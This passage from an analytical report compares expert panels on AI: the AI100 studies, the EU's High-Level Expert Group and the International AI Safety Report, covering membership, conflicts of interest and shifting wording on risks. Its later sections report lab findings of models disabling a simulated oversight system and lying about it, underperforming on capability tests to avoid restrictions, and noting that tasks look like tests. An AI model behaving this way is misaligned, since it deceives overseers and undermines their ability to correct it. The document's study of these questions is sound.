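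The economic conclusion is much more restrained. According to Constantin, the panel wrote that "AI is not yet paying its way", because its effects did not show up in national economic data or in companies' returns. Yet one chipmaker, Nvidia, accounted for more than 15% of the gains in the US stock market in 2025. In 2021 Littman's panel had also found no large effect of AI on the economy as a whole, and suggested that this was because AI was still confined to narrow parts of it. That explanation is harder to accept now that AI is widely used. Still, the two panels gave surprisingly similar answers to much the same question, which suggests that the third panel did not simply raise every estimate to match the excitement around AI.

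### Is scaling running out?

Constantin's headline describes scaling as "running out of road", which is a stronger claim than the first takeaway. By her account, the panel attributed the slowdown to developers' shortage of new, high-quality data and the excessive cost of computing power for frontier models. It expected the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

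Not all of these developments reduce the need for computing power. A model that reasons for longer uses more of it on each answer, so some of the computing moves from training to use. The panel treated this as a shift away from the approach of the previous five years, but someone else could count it as another form of scaling. The same disagreement over what "scaling" means affects the AAAI survey's question about it.

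The emphasis also closely matches the public position of one member, Hooker, who has argued in an essay on the "slow death" of scaling that ever-larger models bring diminishing returns. Her company is betting on systems that adapt efficiently instead, so she has a financial interest in the question. Under the National Academies' rules, a chapter predicting the future of scaling might have required her to step aside or the panel to publish a waiver. But the argument about data is common among researchers with no such stake, and Norvig's long association with Google gives him, if anything, the opposite interest. The match does not show that Hooker wrote or changed the passage.

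The first and twelfth takeaways are also in tension. If the main source of progress is reaching its limits, readers might expect the next five years to be slower, yet the panel told them to prepare to be just as surprised. The two are consistent because the panel wrote "if" and did not promise that the pace would last. An estimate of how likely the pace was to last would have been more useful to policymakers.

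### A sceptical chair and the risks of science fiction

Grosz and Stone had called general-purpose AI science fiction, and the third panel used the same phrase to show how much had changed. However, the tenth takeaway does not name the risks that have emerged, and readers could take it to mean anything from people falling in love with chatbots to machines escaping human control. It then gives existing ethical concerns equal weight, which, as often happens with consensus text, lets people on both sides of the long argument over which matter more accept the sentence.

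The cybersecurity takeaway is more specific and more cautious. The panel described AI systems causing real-world harm as a possibility, although Anthropic had disclosed by September that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests. Stanford HAI's early notice gave October as the release date, so the text was probably nearly complete, and may have been finished, when those disclosures appeared.

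Wooldridge was an unlikely leader for a report that took such risks more seriously. He specialises in multi-agent systems, in which several programs cooperate or compete. In *The Road to Conscious Machines* (2020), a popular history of AI, he was sceptical about the singularity and thought stories like *The Terminator* distracted people from nearer problems. Walsh had published an article called "The Singularity May Never Be Near".

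By contrast, the Center for AI Safety lists Norvig among the people who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. It also lists Eric Horvitz, whose 2014 memo had suggested that anxiety about loss of control might be unwarranted. The third panel therefore included at least one person who had publicly endorsed concern about extinction and at least two known for doubting the more dramatic predictions.

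The picture on general intelligence has clearly changed since 2021. Constantin quotes Wooldridge as saying that "powerful general purpose AI tools" had gone from speculation to everyday reality. Such tools are not necessarily AGI, but the 2016 panel had written that each application needed years of specialised research, whereas Wooldridge was describing single systems that millions of people used for almost anything.

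The panel's last warning was "This report will be out of date by the time you read it." Within weeks that was partly true, which is awkward for a study designed to report every five years. The interval suited a field whose leading researchers, in 2009, found its progress disappointingly gradual. It may still suit slow-moving subjects such as education, but the panel's account of what AI can do will go out of date much sooner.

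### The argument over "handoverism"

Early coverage focused on different parts of the report. Constantin led with scaling and the return on investment. Stanford HAI, in a notice that appears alongside its *Inside the AI Index* (2026), said the panel had found a technology that "has outrun both expectations and governance". The Max-Planck-Gesellschaft's interview with Rahwan, *AI has become a major force shaping our world*, emphasized the concentration of power over AI.

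On 18 November, a *Financial Times* piece headlined "The Dangers Of AI 'Handoverism'" connected the report to a debate in Silicon Valley. Parekh (2026), writing in *AI*, defines handoverism as the idea that humanity will, or should, hand control of its future to AI, gently and by choice. According to Stanford HAI's summary of the piece, the AI100 authors argued that deploying AI is a collective choice, not a technological inevitability, so society has to stay "in the loop".

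Russell worried that people might lose control of machines unintentionally, whereas a handover would be deliberate. The panel's ninth takeaway, on the public's lack of influence, applies to both but most directly to a handover, because a few executives might make that choice for everyone else. The language may also come from a panel member, Rahwan, whose 2018 paper "Society-in-the-Loop" was about how citizens could set and enforce the terms on which algorithms govern them.

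### Three panels compared

| | 2016 | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Peter Stone | Michael Littman | Michael Wooldridge |
| Members | 17 | 17 | 12 |
| Computer scientists | 12 | 7 | At least 7 |
| Other disciplines | 5 | 9 | None among the seven members named in press coverage |
| Developers | At least 5 | At least 4 | At least 2 |
| Members working in the United States | 14 | 12 | At most 7 |
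| Scope | Eight areas of life in a typical North American city, to 2030 | 12 standing questions and two from workshops | The same 12 standing questions and two deep dives |
| General AI | Far off; superhuman robots probably impossible | Fully general systems still far off, with some progress | General-purpose tools now in everyday use |
| Main dangers | Lost jobs, biased decisions, control of media; no imminent threat to humankind | Techno-solutionism, statistical justice, disinformation, medical discrimination; loss of control in brief | Cyberattacks, military AI, faked recordings, concentrated power, risks once seen as science fiction |

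The table counts Rahwan as a computer scientist. Its 2026 dangers come from a list of headline conclusions, while its 2021 dangers come from a chapter. Headline conclusions tend to be more dramatic than chapters, so the change in tone since 2021 may look larger than it was.

No member of the 2016 or 2021 panels worked in China, and none of the seven members named in 2026 does. The 2026 panel worried that American and Chinese organisations would control the most advanced AI, but it probably knew the American ones much better.

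### New authors, new questions or new events?

AI100 changed both the authors and the questions between its 2016 and 2021 reports. New events explain less of the shift between the reports than they seem to. The news organisation ProPublica published its well-known investigation of racial bias in software that predicts reoffending in May 2016, four months before the first report. The study of predictive policing that Littman's panel cited and the evidence on Chicago's list of likely shooters were also available that year. The first panel could have emphasised this material, but it chose to stress that AI might reduce discrimination.

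New authors and new questions therefore better explain the 2021 panel's concern with social harms. The two are hard to separate because the Standing Committee first decided to ask about prediction and care, then recruited people who had studied those subjects. A panel of 12 computer scientists would also have had to answer the question about dangers, and would probably have named some of the same ones, since bias was by then a large subject within computer science. But it might not have put techno-solutionism first.

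The 2021 and 2026 reports are easier to compare because the standing questions stayed the same. A change in wording therefore cannot explain why the answers about dangers moved towards cyberattacks, war and risks familiar from science fiction. An influx of outsiders cannot explain it either, since the share of computer scientists almost certainly rose. If insiders play down danger, that rise should have made the 2026 report milder.

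All three chairs had doubted the danger before they took the job. Stone had served on AAAI's sceptical panel in 2008–09, Littman wrote a 2015 article titled "'Rise of the Machines' Is Not a Likely Future", and Wooldridge had dismissed much the same fear in his book. Yet the first panel rejected the danger, the second mentioned it, and the third reported that some of it had arrived. The AAAI panels moved in the same direction under different leaders.

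New events are the most likely reason for this later change. ChatGPT, wars fought with AI and convincing fake video all came after the second report, and each contributed to at least one of the third panel's takeaways. Events can also change what people can respectably say. After Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others signed the 2023 statement, a professor could discuss extinction without seeming eccentric. Some members of the 2021 panel may already have been worried and kept quiet. Hadfield, who served on that panel, signed the statement. Melanie Mitchell, another member, argued in a public debate in June 2023 that AI did not pose an existential threat.

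Walsh is the only person known to have answered the standing questions twice, which allows a small test of how panel membership shapes the reports. He had helped organise a widely signed open letter against autonomous weapons in 2015, and Michael Horowitz, an expert on military technology, also served on the 2021 panel. Yet the 2021 report mentioned weapons only in passing, while the 2026 report gave them their own takeaway. Walsh's concern and the question had stayed the same, but armies had started using AI in wars. AI100 could easily extend this test by asking the other 16 members of the 2021 panel to answer the question about dangers again.

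## The European Union's expert group on AI, 2018–19

The European Union's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published a draft that marked the passages its members could not agree on, and one member then told the press how the wording had changed. AI100, by contrast, publishes its panels' finished reports but not the disagreements behind them. The EU group wrote ethics guidelines rather than a forecast, but it still had to decide how to describe dangers that AI100's panels also considered, including general AI.

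### How the Commission chose 52 experts

The European Commission, the EU's executive, invited applications to join the group in March 2018. Its *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members* began with AI's benefits for health, farming and business. About 500 people and organisations applied, according to AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin research and advocacy group that itself won a seat. The Commission announced the 52 members in June. They were asked to write voluntary ethics guidelines and then recommendations on policy and investment.

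Applicants needed proven experience with AI. Breton (2022) told the European Parliament in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* that those applying in a personal capacity also had to be free of anything that could create a conflict of interest. Nathalie Smuha (2019), a lawyer who had coordinated the group for the Commission, wrote in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that companies had seats because they would have to put the guidelines into practice. At the US National Academies, the companies' financial stake would normally have disqualified them.

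| Members' sector | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 23 | 23 |
| Universities and research | 19 | 17 |
| Civil society and public bodies | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 52 | 50 |

The opening figures come from slides that Thomas Metzinger prepared for an event at the European Parliament (Metzinger 2019), and the closing figures come from Breton. Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz known for his work on consciousness, was a member of the group. He counted only four philosophers among its 52 members.

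In *No red lines*, an article AlgorithmWatch published in translation, Klöver and Fanta also counted four ethics experts. They grouped three industry lobby groups with the 23 companies, which gave industry exactly half the seats. The table must include those three groups in another row, most likely civil society.

VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board* lists AXA, Bayer and BMW among the industry members' employers. These companies mainly use AI in other businesses, but at least seven members count as AI developers. Six worked for Google, IBM, Nokia Bell Labs, SAP, Zalando and Element AI, and the seventh, chair Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on SAP's supervisory board. The published tallies sort members by sector, so they don't include a full count by discipline.

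### The draft and the final text

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence had six months from its first meeting to produce a draft and three more to revise it. It released its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 18 December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and published the final guidelines on 8 April 2019.

| | December 2018 | April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles | Five, including beneficence ("do good") | Four, without beneficence |
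| Contested uses of AI | "Critical concerns", in the chapter on ethical purpose | "Critical concerns", in the last section, after a list of opportunities |
| Governments scoring their citizens | Should "never" happen systematically | Citizens' rights need safeguarding |
| Conflicts between principles | No set way to resolve them | If no trade-off is ethically acceptable, the system should not go ahead in that form |
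| General AI and artificial consciousness | Named in the main text and explained in footnotes | Named only in a footnote |

The best-known dispute was about "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining them. Klöver and Fanta report that the two held several workshops and proposed limits on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by face recognition, and AI systems that hide that they are AI.

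The same four subjects appear in the December draft, which supports Metzinger's account of what he and Bergmann had proposed. But the heading was already "Critical concerns raised by AI", and the group had qualified most of the entries. For example, it objected to mass scoring "without consent in deviation of fundamental rights", which does not rule out scoring with consent. It also noted that autonomous weapons might reduce collateral damage. The firmest wording, "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government", was in a different section, on fundamental rights. In April the group dropped that sentence and wrote only that AI could harm citizens' rights, which should be safeguarded.

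The two public texts therefore confirm that the wording on scoring became softer, but they cannot show who removed the phrase "red lines", because that seems to have happened before the first was published.

The passage on longer-term concerns changed more visibly. In December the group called such concerns "by their very nature speculative" and probably very unlikely, but said the harm could in some cases be very high. It gave three examples:

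- Artificial consciousness, meaning systems with subjective experience. A footnote warned that these could suffer on a large scale and might need rights.
- Artificial moral agents, which would reach their own moral judgements and act on them. The group thought they could make it harder to hold people responsible.
- General AI that improves itself without supervision. It might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had built those values in carefully.

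The group recommended investing in research to reduce uncertainty about these risks. It also warned that the passage had been "highly controversial" and that members had not agreed on how far the examples raised concerns.

In the April guidelines, the group cut this section to a short paragraph on longer-term concerns, which calls for regular assessments of them. It moved the examples to a footnote, where it wrote that some members took them seriously and many others thought them unrealistic. It removed the detailed warnings about suffering and self-improvement. Klöver and Fanta overstated the change when they wrote that the section "disappeared completely".

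That footnote is unusual for a consensus text because it discloses that the members disagreed. It does not give numbers or names, however, and "unrealistic" could mean impossible or just far away. By 2026 AI100's third panel was describing general-purpose tools in everyday use, so the sceptics seem to have been too confident in their doubts about general AI. Hardly anyone would yet say the same of their doubts about machine consciousness.

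### Metzinger's account

Metzinger first complained about the guidelines before they were public. His slides for the Parliament event are dated 19 March 2019, the last day of the group's final meeting before it delivered the text. They include the sentence "There are no non-negotiable Red Lines any more." He called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated". In an April newspaper article, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* excerpts, he described them as "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague".

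He told Klöver and Fanta that the group's many industry representatives had pushed to delete the term "red lines" from the whole document. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC in the group, said industry members wanted to play down AI's risks. She said Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the technology lobby group Digitaleurope, had made sure the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

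Metzinger later described the opponents a little more broadly. In *The Rules Governing AI Are Being Shaped by Tech Firms* (2021), he blamed what the article called "tech's allies" and said too many members came from industry or were aligned with it. This description is hard to test because it can cover any academic who sided with the companies.

Metzinger is a good witness to what he proposed and to what people said in front of him. Pachl's agreement makes the account of the red lines more credible, although she was not neutral, as industry's main opponent in the group. Neither could know for certain why other members objected. Some may have thought that a ban made no sense in guidelines that were voluntary under the Commission's mandate. Metzinger also had a professional interest. In his slides, he proposed spending 12.5% of the investment on a European ethics centre and a network across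 universities.

He was not hostile to the project as a whole. The newspaper article that called the guidelines lukewarm also called them the best in the world on the subject, and in 2021 he told Forschung & Lehre, a German magazine for academics, that the basic European idea was exactly right.

### Did only industry object?

Smuha answered the charge of industry control by pointing to the group's rules. The group had to adopt the guidelines by consensus if possible, so no set of members could impose its views on the others. Any member could refuse to sign and publish a dissent instead, but nobody did, including Metzinger.

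This is a good reply to the claim that industry wrote the guidelines, but a weaker one to the claim that industry removed things from them. When a text needs general agreement, a determined minority can block a sentence even if it lacks the support to add one. The lack of dissents doesn't settle the matter either, since Metzinger signed the guidelines and publicly criticised them within weeks. The guidelines also state that members did not necessarily agree with every sentence.

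Smuha also wrote that on the most controversial points, members' opinions "often did not at all reflect the stakeholder groups". Her examples were general AI and the principle of beneficence. She did not mention red lines there, so her observation leaves Metzinger's main complaint largely unanswered.

Other evidence supports her on general AI. Klöver and Fanta report that Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, both academics known for their work on AI ethics, threatened to leave the group if the long-term concerns stayed in. Klöver and Fanta don't say who described the threat, and they include no response from either academic. But Smuha confirms that the group argued about general AI and artificial moral agents "until the last hour of the last meeting". She adds that members widely accepted the need to assess long-term risks but disagreed about whether these two possibilities belonged among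 them.

*How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* reports that Floridi had extensive funding ties to large technology companies, which someone who suspects industry influence could cite as evidence that he was not fully independent. Researchers have compared financial interests with votes on medical committees, but the same cannot be done for the expert group because it published no votes. Crawford and Calo had argued that fears about future AI can distract people from systems already in use, so a technology company would not necessarily want general AI left out.

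Supporters of the stronger wording also came from more than one camp. Bergmann worked for a company that built AI systems, yet he helped draft the red lines. Metzinger also had help from outside the group, which a count of the group's members would miss. Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician, writes in his 2019 blog post *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that he and Metzinger collaborated on some text near the end, but that it did not reach the final version.

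The red lines dispute fits the complaint about developers and their allies fairly well, but the dispute over general AI looks more like a disagreement among researchers about what is plausible. Having more ethicists in the group would not necessarily have saved the passage.

### Ethics washing

Metzinger's broader charge was "ethics washing", which he defined in his slides as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. He applied the term to politicians as well as companies. The term was not new, and Smuha cites a 2018 essay in which Ben Wagner had already described ethics as an escape from regulation. Metzinger told a conference covered by Times Higher Education that he wanted universities to take the debate "out of the hands of the industry".

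Commenters on the December draft raised the same worry, and the group set up a small legal task force to review the text. The revised version separates obeying the law from behaving ethically and requires trustworthy AI to do both. It also keeps the draft's statement that the guidelines were not a substitute for regulation. Smuha thought it unfair to blame the members for writing non-binding guidelines, since the Commission had asked for them. She pointed out that many EU laws already applied to AI and that nobody had declared a pause on new ones.

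Klöver and Fanta report that the group suspended its discussion of new laws in November 2018 because it feared the guidelines would be late. The pause was short, and in June 2019 the same 52-seat group published policy recommendations that called for a ban on mass-scale scoring of individuals and asked the EU to consider binding rules for the other critical concerns. The group thus recommended a prohibition in a document about law only weeks after leaving red lines out of its April ethics guidelines. This suggests that the group's assignment, as well as its membership, affected the wording of the guidelines.

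Academic critics have focused on what the documents emphasise. Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024), in *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, argue that the phrase "trustworthy AI" is open enough for companies, ethicists and regulators all to accept, but that industry's demands nevertheless dominate the guidelines. They rely on a close reading of the text, which can identify a slant but not who introduced it. Michael Veale, a legal scholar at University College London, criticised the policy recommendations in 2020 for neglecting the power that companies gain from controlling data and computing infrastructure, a criticism that does not depend on who the group's members were.

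### What became law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits some of what Metzinger and Bergmann had wanted to rule out:

- Social scoring is illegal when it leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to penalties in an unrelated part of someone's life.
- Police may not use live face recognition in public places, except for listed purposes such as finding missing people. Nobody may build face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet.
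- Hidden AI systems are subject to disclosure rules instead of a general ban. People must usually be told when they are dealing with a machine.
- Military systems are outside the Act, so it does not restrict autonomous weapons.

The Act also bans certain kinds of manipulation and most emotion recognition at work and in schools. In spring 2026, EU negotiators were discussing further bans, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent (Council of the EU, 2026).

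The Act makes it hard to argue that the guidelines prevented regulation, though how much they contributed to it is less clear. Burri's *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence* describes "fuzzy ethics" spreading into domestic law. But when the Commission set out its plans in February 2020, Metzinger and a fellow member, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts.

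The Commission has since separated two roles that the 2018 group combined. In June 2026 it appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 experts to give opinions on general-purpose AI and its risks, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). Companies, civil society groups and academics sit on a separate 174-member Advisory Forum.

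## The International AI Safety Report

AI companies review drafts of the International AI Safety Report, a series that began in 2024, but do not write them. This is a smaller role than companies had in the European Commission's expert group, where the Commission gave them almost half the seats. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has the final say over the report's wording.

Each edition summarises published research on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It covers what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how to manage those risks.

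### Three editions in two years

Governments at the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, agreed to support the report. The UK, as host, commissioned Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, to chair it. An interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, 2024), came out six months after the summit. The first full edition was *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), and Bengio and colleagues published the second in February 2026.

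| | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit it preceded | Seoul | Paris | Delhi |
| Experts, by the report's own count | 75 | 96 | Over 100 |
| Writers, including lead writers | 16 | 29 | 33 |
| Companies that reviewed drafts | 0 | 14 | 18 |

The totals in the second row overstate the size of the writing team. In their introduction to the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues say the team had more than 100 experts, but they include advisers nominated by governments. In their description of the process, they list just over 30 members.

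### Who has the final say

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first two publications. The chair decides the scope, appoints the writers and makes the final decision on content, "including wording in the final version". The chair also appoints senior advisers, who guide the writers and comment on drafts.

The countries invited to Bletchley, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominate one member of an Expert Advisory Panel. The panel advises the chair and must meet at least twice for each report. If its members cannot agree, the chair decides, and members who still object may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

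The UK government said these principles drew on the practice of bodies such as the IPCC, but no government approves this report line by line. Governments choose the advisers but have no veto over the text. This probably helped Bengio publish an interim report within six months of the summit.

The 2026 edition has the same hierarchy. Specialists outside the team read early drafts, and then the panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups read a consolidated draft. The writers incorporate comments "where appropriate". According to Bengio and colleagues, the panel provided "technical feedback only" and does not endorse any policy, while the chair has ultimate responsibility for the report.

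The UK government, which sponsors the report, is more involved in the work than the US National Academies would allow a sponsor to be. The secretariat sits mainly in the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and the UK government (2025) has agreed to keep providing it until a long-term international host is found. Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat advises the chair on which writers to appoint, collates the panel's comments and coordinates the resulting edits. The report also cites the institute's research. This access does not prove that the government influenced the report, and Bengio wrote in 2024 that the government's agreement to "complete independence" for the scientists had been important to him.

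Bengio's views were public when the UK chose him, since he had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. But he has also appointed people who disagree with him. The 24 senior advisers for 2026 include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who share much of his concern, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, one of the report's writers, are known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread gradually.

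### The writers and the panel, counted separately

The count below includes the writers that Bengio and colleagues list for 2026. The panel figures come from the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, a membership list of July 2025, with two changes. They include Australia's later nominee, Liming Zhu of the national science agency, and omit the American nominee on the July list. The United States is not among the countries named in the 2026 edition, and Bengio confirmed that it had declined to back the report. The resulting 32 seats match the 29 nations and three international bodies that Bengio and colleagues count.

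| Main employer | Writers | Advisory panel |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | 18 | 8 |
| Think tanks and other specialist bodies | 12 | 3 |
| Governments and public agencies | 1 | 15 |
| International organisations | 0 | 3 |
| Companies | 0 | 2 |
| Independent | 2 | 0 |
| Seat vacant in July 2025 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 33 | 32 |

The report's writers are mostly researchers. The panel does not write the report, and its members are mostly officials, including Canada's chief science adviser, the head of Israel's national plan for AI infrastructure and a director general in Türkiye's industry ministry. Many of them are well placed to judge whether a minister could use the report.

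The report's writers and its advisory panel also come from different places. Concordia AI, in Beijing, seems to be the only organisation outside Europe and North America that employs a writer. The panel has members from Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, among others. Calling the report the work of experts from 30 countries therefore describes the panel much more accurately than the writers.

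The lists seldom give disciplines. At least eight writers and nine panel members are computer scientists, about a quarter of each group. The true shares are probably higher because many posts have no clear field. The other writers include the philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Carina Prunkl, who is one of the two lead writers. Cameron Jones is a psychologist, and Scott Singer works on international affairs.

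At least nine writers work for organisations that mainly study advanced AI or extreme risks, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. People who take such jobs usually think the risks deserve attention, which would not show up in a count of writers by discipline.

None of the report's writers counts as a developer based on their listed employer, although Girish Sastry used to work for OpenAI and David Duvenaud spent time at Anthropic. On the panel, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, who also served on the 2021 AI100 panel and AAAI's 2025 panel, clearly counts as a developer. Fahad Albalawi arguably does too, because his employer, the Saudi data and AI authority, has developed an Arabic language model.

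Bengio is the hardest person to classify. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build AI systems that make predictions without pursuing goals of their own. The head of the Allen Institute for AI, also a non-profit, counted as a developer on the first AI100 panel, so Bengio should count as one from 2025. In the 2026 edition, the section on loss of control mentions research into "non-agentic AI systems that are trustworthy by design", which is LawZero's approach. The passage is short and lists such research as one direction among several. LawZero appears beside Bengio's name in the list of contributors, so readers can make the connection.

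### Advice without recommendations

The rules require the International AI Safety Report to be neutral on policy and make no recommendations. Many sections instead end with challenges for policymakers. On loss of control, for example, the report says, without judging which is worse, that restricting AI in critical settings may reduce its benefits, while broad deployment may increase the risk if safeguards fail.

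Evidence is hard to keep separate from advice. A heading in the 2026 summary reads "layering multiple approaches offers more robust risk management". IISD, a research institute that covers sustainable development, wrote that the report "recommends" doing so. Lead writer Stephen Clare gave advice more directly in an interview with China Daily, saying policymakers should make it a priority to understand the "potentially quite wild situation that we're in".

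Under the rules, the writers should also say where experts agree, where they disagree and why. In 2025 they wrote that future progress could be "anything from slow to extremely rapid" and explained that much of the dispute was about whether larger models would overcome the limits of current ones. That explanation is useful, but the range excludes almost nothing, and readers cannot tell whether one expert in ten or nine in ten expected extremely rapid progress. For 2026 the writers added forecasts and four scenarios for 2030, which run from stagnation to acceleration.

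Much of the report's policy argument rests on what the writers call the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but good evidence about its effects takes time to collect. Governments that act early may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting may leave them unprepared when harm arrives. Bengio described two partial solutions in 2025. Companies and governments can agree in advance on measures that take effect when specified evidence of danger appears, or regulators can require developers to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model.

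The two sides of the dilemma are not equally bad, although it sounds even-handed. Governments can often repeal a useless rule, but the writers warn that waiting could "make mitigation impossible". A reader who accepts that description has some reason to act early, even though the report never recommends it. But the dilemma does not show which of many uncertain risks deserve early action, and someone could use it to defend almost any precaution.

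The report has the same delay. The writers finished the 2025 edition on 5 December 2024, and later that month OpenAI announced results from its o3 model. Bengio added a chair's note in which he wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that "many experts, including myself, thought was out of reach". He thought progress might stay fast or even accelerate, but cautioned that nobody yet had evidence of o3's real-world effects. Daggers throughout the summary refer readers to the note.

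The rules give Bengio control of the text, so he could have rewritten the affected passages. The separate note instead let readers see both the group's conclusions and what its chair thought had changed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) then tried another remedy that October, publishing a shorter update on capabilities and risks in *International AI Safety Report 2025*.

### Loss of control in three editions

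All three editions have a section on loss of control, and its wording shows how the report's account of an uncertain risk has changed.

| | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Society "can no longer meaningfully constrain" some advanced AI agents | Systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control" | Systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is "extremely costly or impossible" |
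| Systems of the day | "No significant loss of control risk" | "Not capable of undermining human control" | "Early signs of relevant capabilities", but too weak to cause loss of control |
| Range of expert opinion | Implausible, likely, or a "low-likelihood" risk worth considering | Implausible, likely, or a "modest-likelihood" risk worth attention | Implausible, or likely enough to merit attention |
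| Worst outcome | "Catastrophic harm to humans" in hypothetical scenarios | Marginalisation or extinction of humanity | Marginalisation or extinction of humanity |

The change from "low" to "modest" is small but important because it raises the probability attributed to people in the middle of the debate. Bengio cited no survey or other measurement to support it. In 2026 the writers removed the adjective and merged the two more worried groups, so the section no longer distinguishes people who think disaster is likely from those who think it is only possible.

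The report also changed how it described the 2023 statement on extinction. The 2024 version noted that the signatories had not explicitly referred to loss of control. The 2025 version said that loss of control was "among the concerns" that had led people to sign. Both descriptions can be true, but the later one links the statement more closely to this risk.

The argument that many goals give an AI system reason to resist interference became more precise. AAAI's 2025 panel also made this argument. Bengio's interim report relied largely on mathematical versions of it, but warned that most of these mathematical models assume a randomly chosen goal, whereas developers can influence the goals of real systems.

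The 2025 International AI Safety Report separates two questions: whether future systems will be able to undermine control, and whether they will use that ability. A system might do so because someone instructs it to, or because it is misaligned, meaning that it tends to act against the intentions of its developers and users. Misalignment can arise when training rewards the wrong behaviour, or when a system draws the wrong lesson from good training. For example, researchers trained a program to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the program ignored it and went to the old location.

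The 2026 report added a third condition, that people must deploy the system where it has the opportunity to cause harm. It divided this into the importance of the systems the AI deals with, its access to resources such as the internet, and the actions it has permission to take. For example, an AI that can rent cloud computers could copy itself more easily than a customer service chatbot. The scheme closely resembles one that Apollo Research published in late 2025, and Apollo's Charlotte Stix was one of the report's writers. She may have brought the idea to the group, although any careful reviewer would probably have found it.

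The evidence also changed a great deal. By 2026 the writers could cite laboratory tests in which researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about it. In other experiments, models scored lower on tests of their abilities when given information that a high score would lead to restrictions. OpenAI's o3 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a task looked like a test. Bengio and colleagues stressed that models showed such behaviour inconsistently and usually failed in basic ways or were caught.

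New evidence is therefore the best explanation for the firmer account of capabilities in 2026. The earlier change from "low" to "modest" is harder to explain. All 16 people who wrote the interim report returned for the 2025 edition and may have changed their minds, or the change may have come from the 13 people who joined them, several of whom specialised in AI safety or governance. Outsiders cannot tell who wanted the new word without seeing the drafts or review comments.

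Both full editions of the International AI Safety Report include the same sentence saying that policymakers must prepare for a risk whose "likelihood, nature, and timing remains unusually ambiguous".

Some of the reassurance in the 2026 edition soon went out of date. The writers said that the best agents could dependably complete some programming tasks that would take a person half an hour, but that agents reliably failed on longer tasks. By the end of the year, agents were often finishing tasks of a day or more. The writers had warned readers to expect rapid change, though, because the length of task that agents could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

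### The Irish dissent and the argument about scope

Only one panel member recorded a differing view in the interim report. Ciarán Seoighe, of Ireland's science funding agency, thought the tone "excessively negative". He worried that policymakers might conclude the outlook was bleak whatever they did, and so pay less attention to the report. He also asked for more on AI's effects on education, democracy and the information people receive, and for a discussion of regulation alongside technical solutions. He called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission.

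The report's remit explains much of its tone. Bengio had restricted it to risks and ways of managing them, and the report described the benefits of general-purpose AI as vast but outside its scope. A more optimistic panel with the same remit would also have produced a long list of dangers. The writers also tried to avoid fatalism. The interim report said that nothing about the future of AI was inevitable, and the 2025 report made this a key finding under the heading "AI does not happen to us".

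Seoighe's request for broader coverage was less successful, since the 2026 edition dropped bias and several other broad topics. Bengio and colleagues argued that careful analysis was most valuable where uncertainty was greatest, and that the UN's panel and others would cover the broader effects. They did add a section on human autonomy, which discusses whether relying on AI weakens critical thinking and whether some users become emotionally dependent on chatbots.

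The division of labour is reasonable if policymakers read both sets of reports. But a minister who reads only this one will learn much more about AI systems evading oversight than about AI systems unfairly rejecting job applicants. The title does not indicate this, since many people would consider discrimination a safety problem.

The writing team changed along with the scope. Only 13 of the 33 writers in 2026 had worked on the 2025 edition. Those who left included Emma Strubell, who researches AI's energy use, Deborah Raji, who studies bias and auditing, and Shayne Longpre, who studies the sources of training data and consent to its use. The narrower scope left less work for researchers in these fields, although some security and technical researchers left too. The choice of scope probably shaped the membership more than the reverse.

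Neither full edition has a section for differing views. Bengio may have satisfied the panel, or members may have seen little point in dissenting from a report their governments had not formally endorsed.

### A system-safety objection

Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, made a more fundamental criticism in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). He works in system safety, a tradition that developed in fields such as aerospace. Its engineers treat an accident as a failure of a whole system, including the operators, managers and regulators around a machine.

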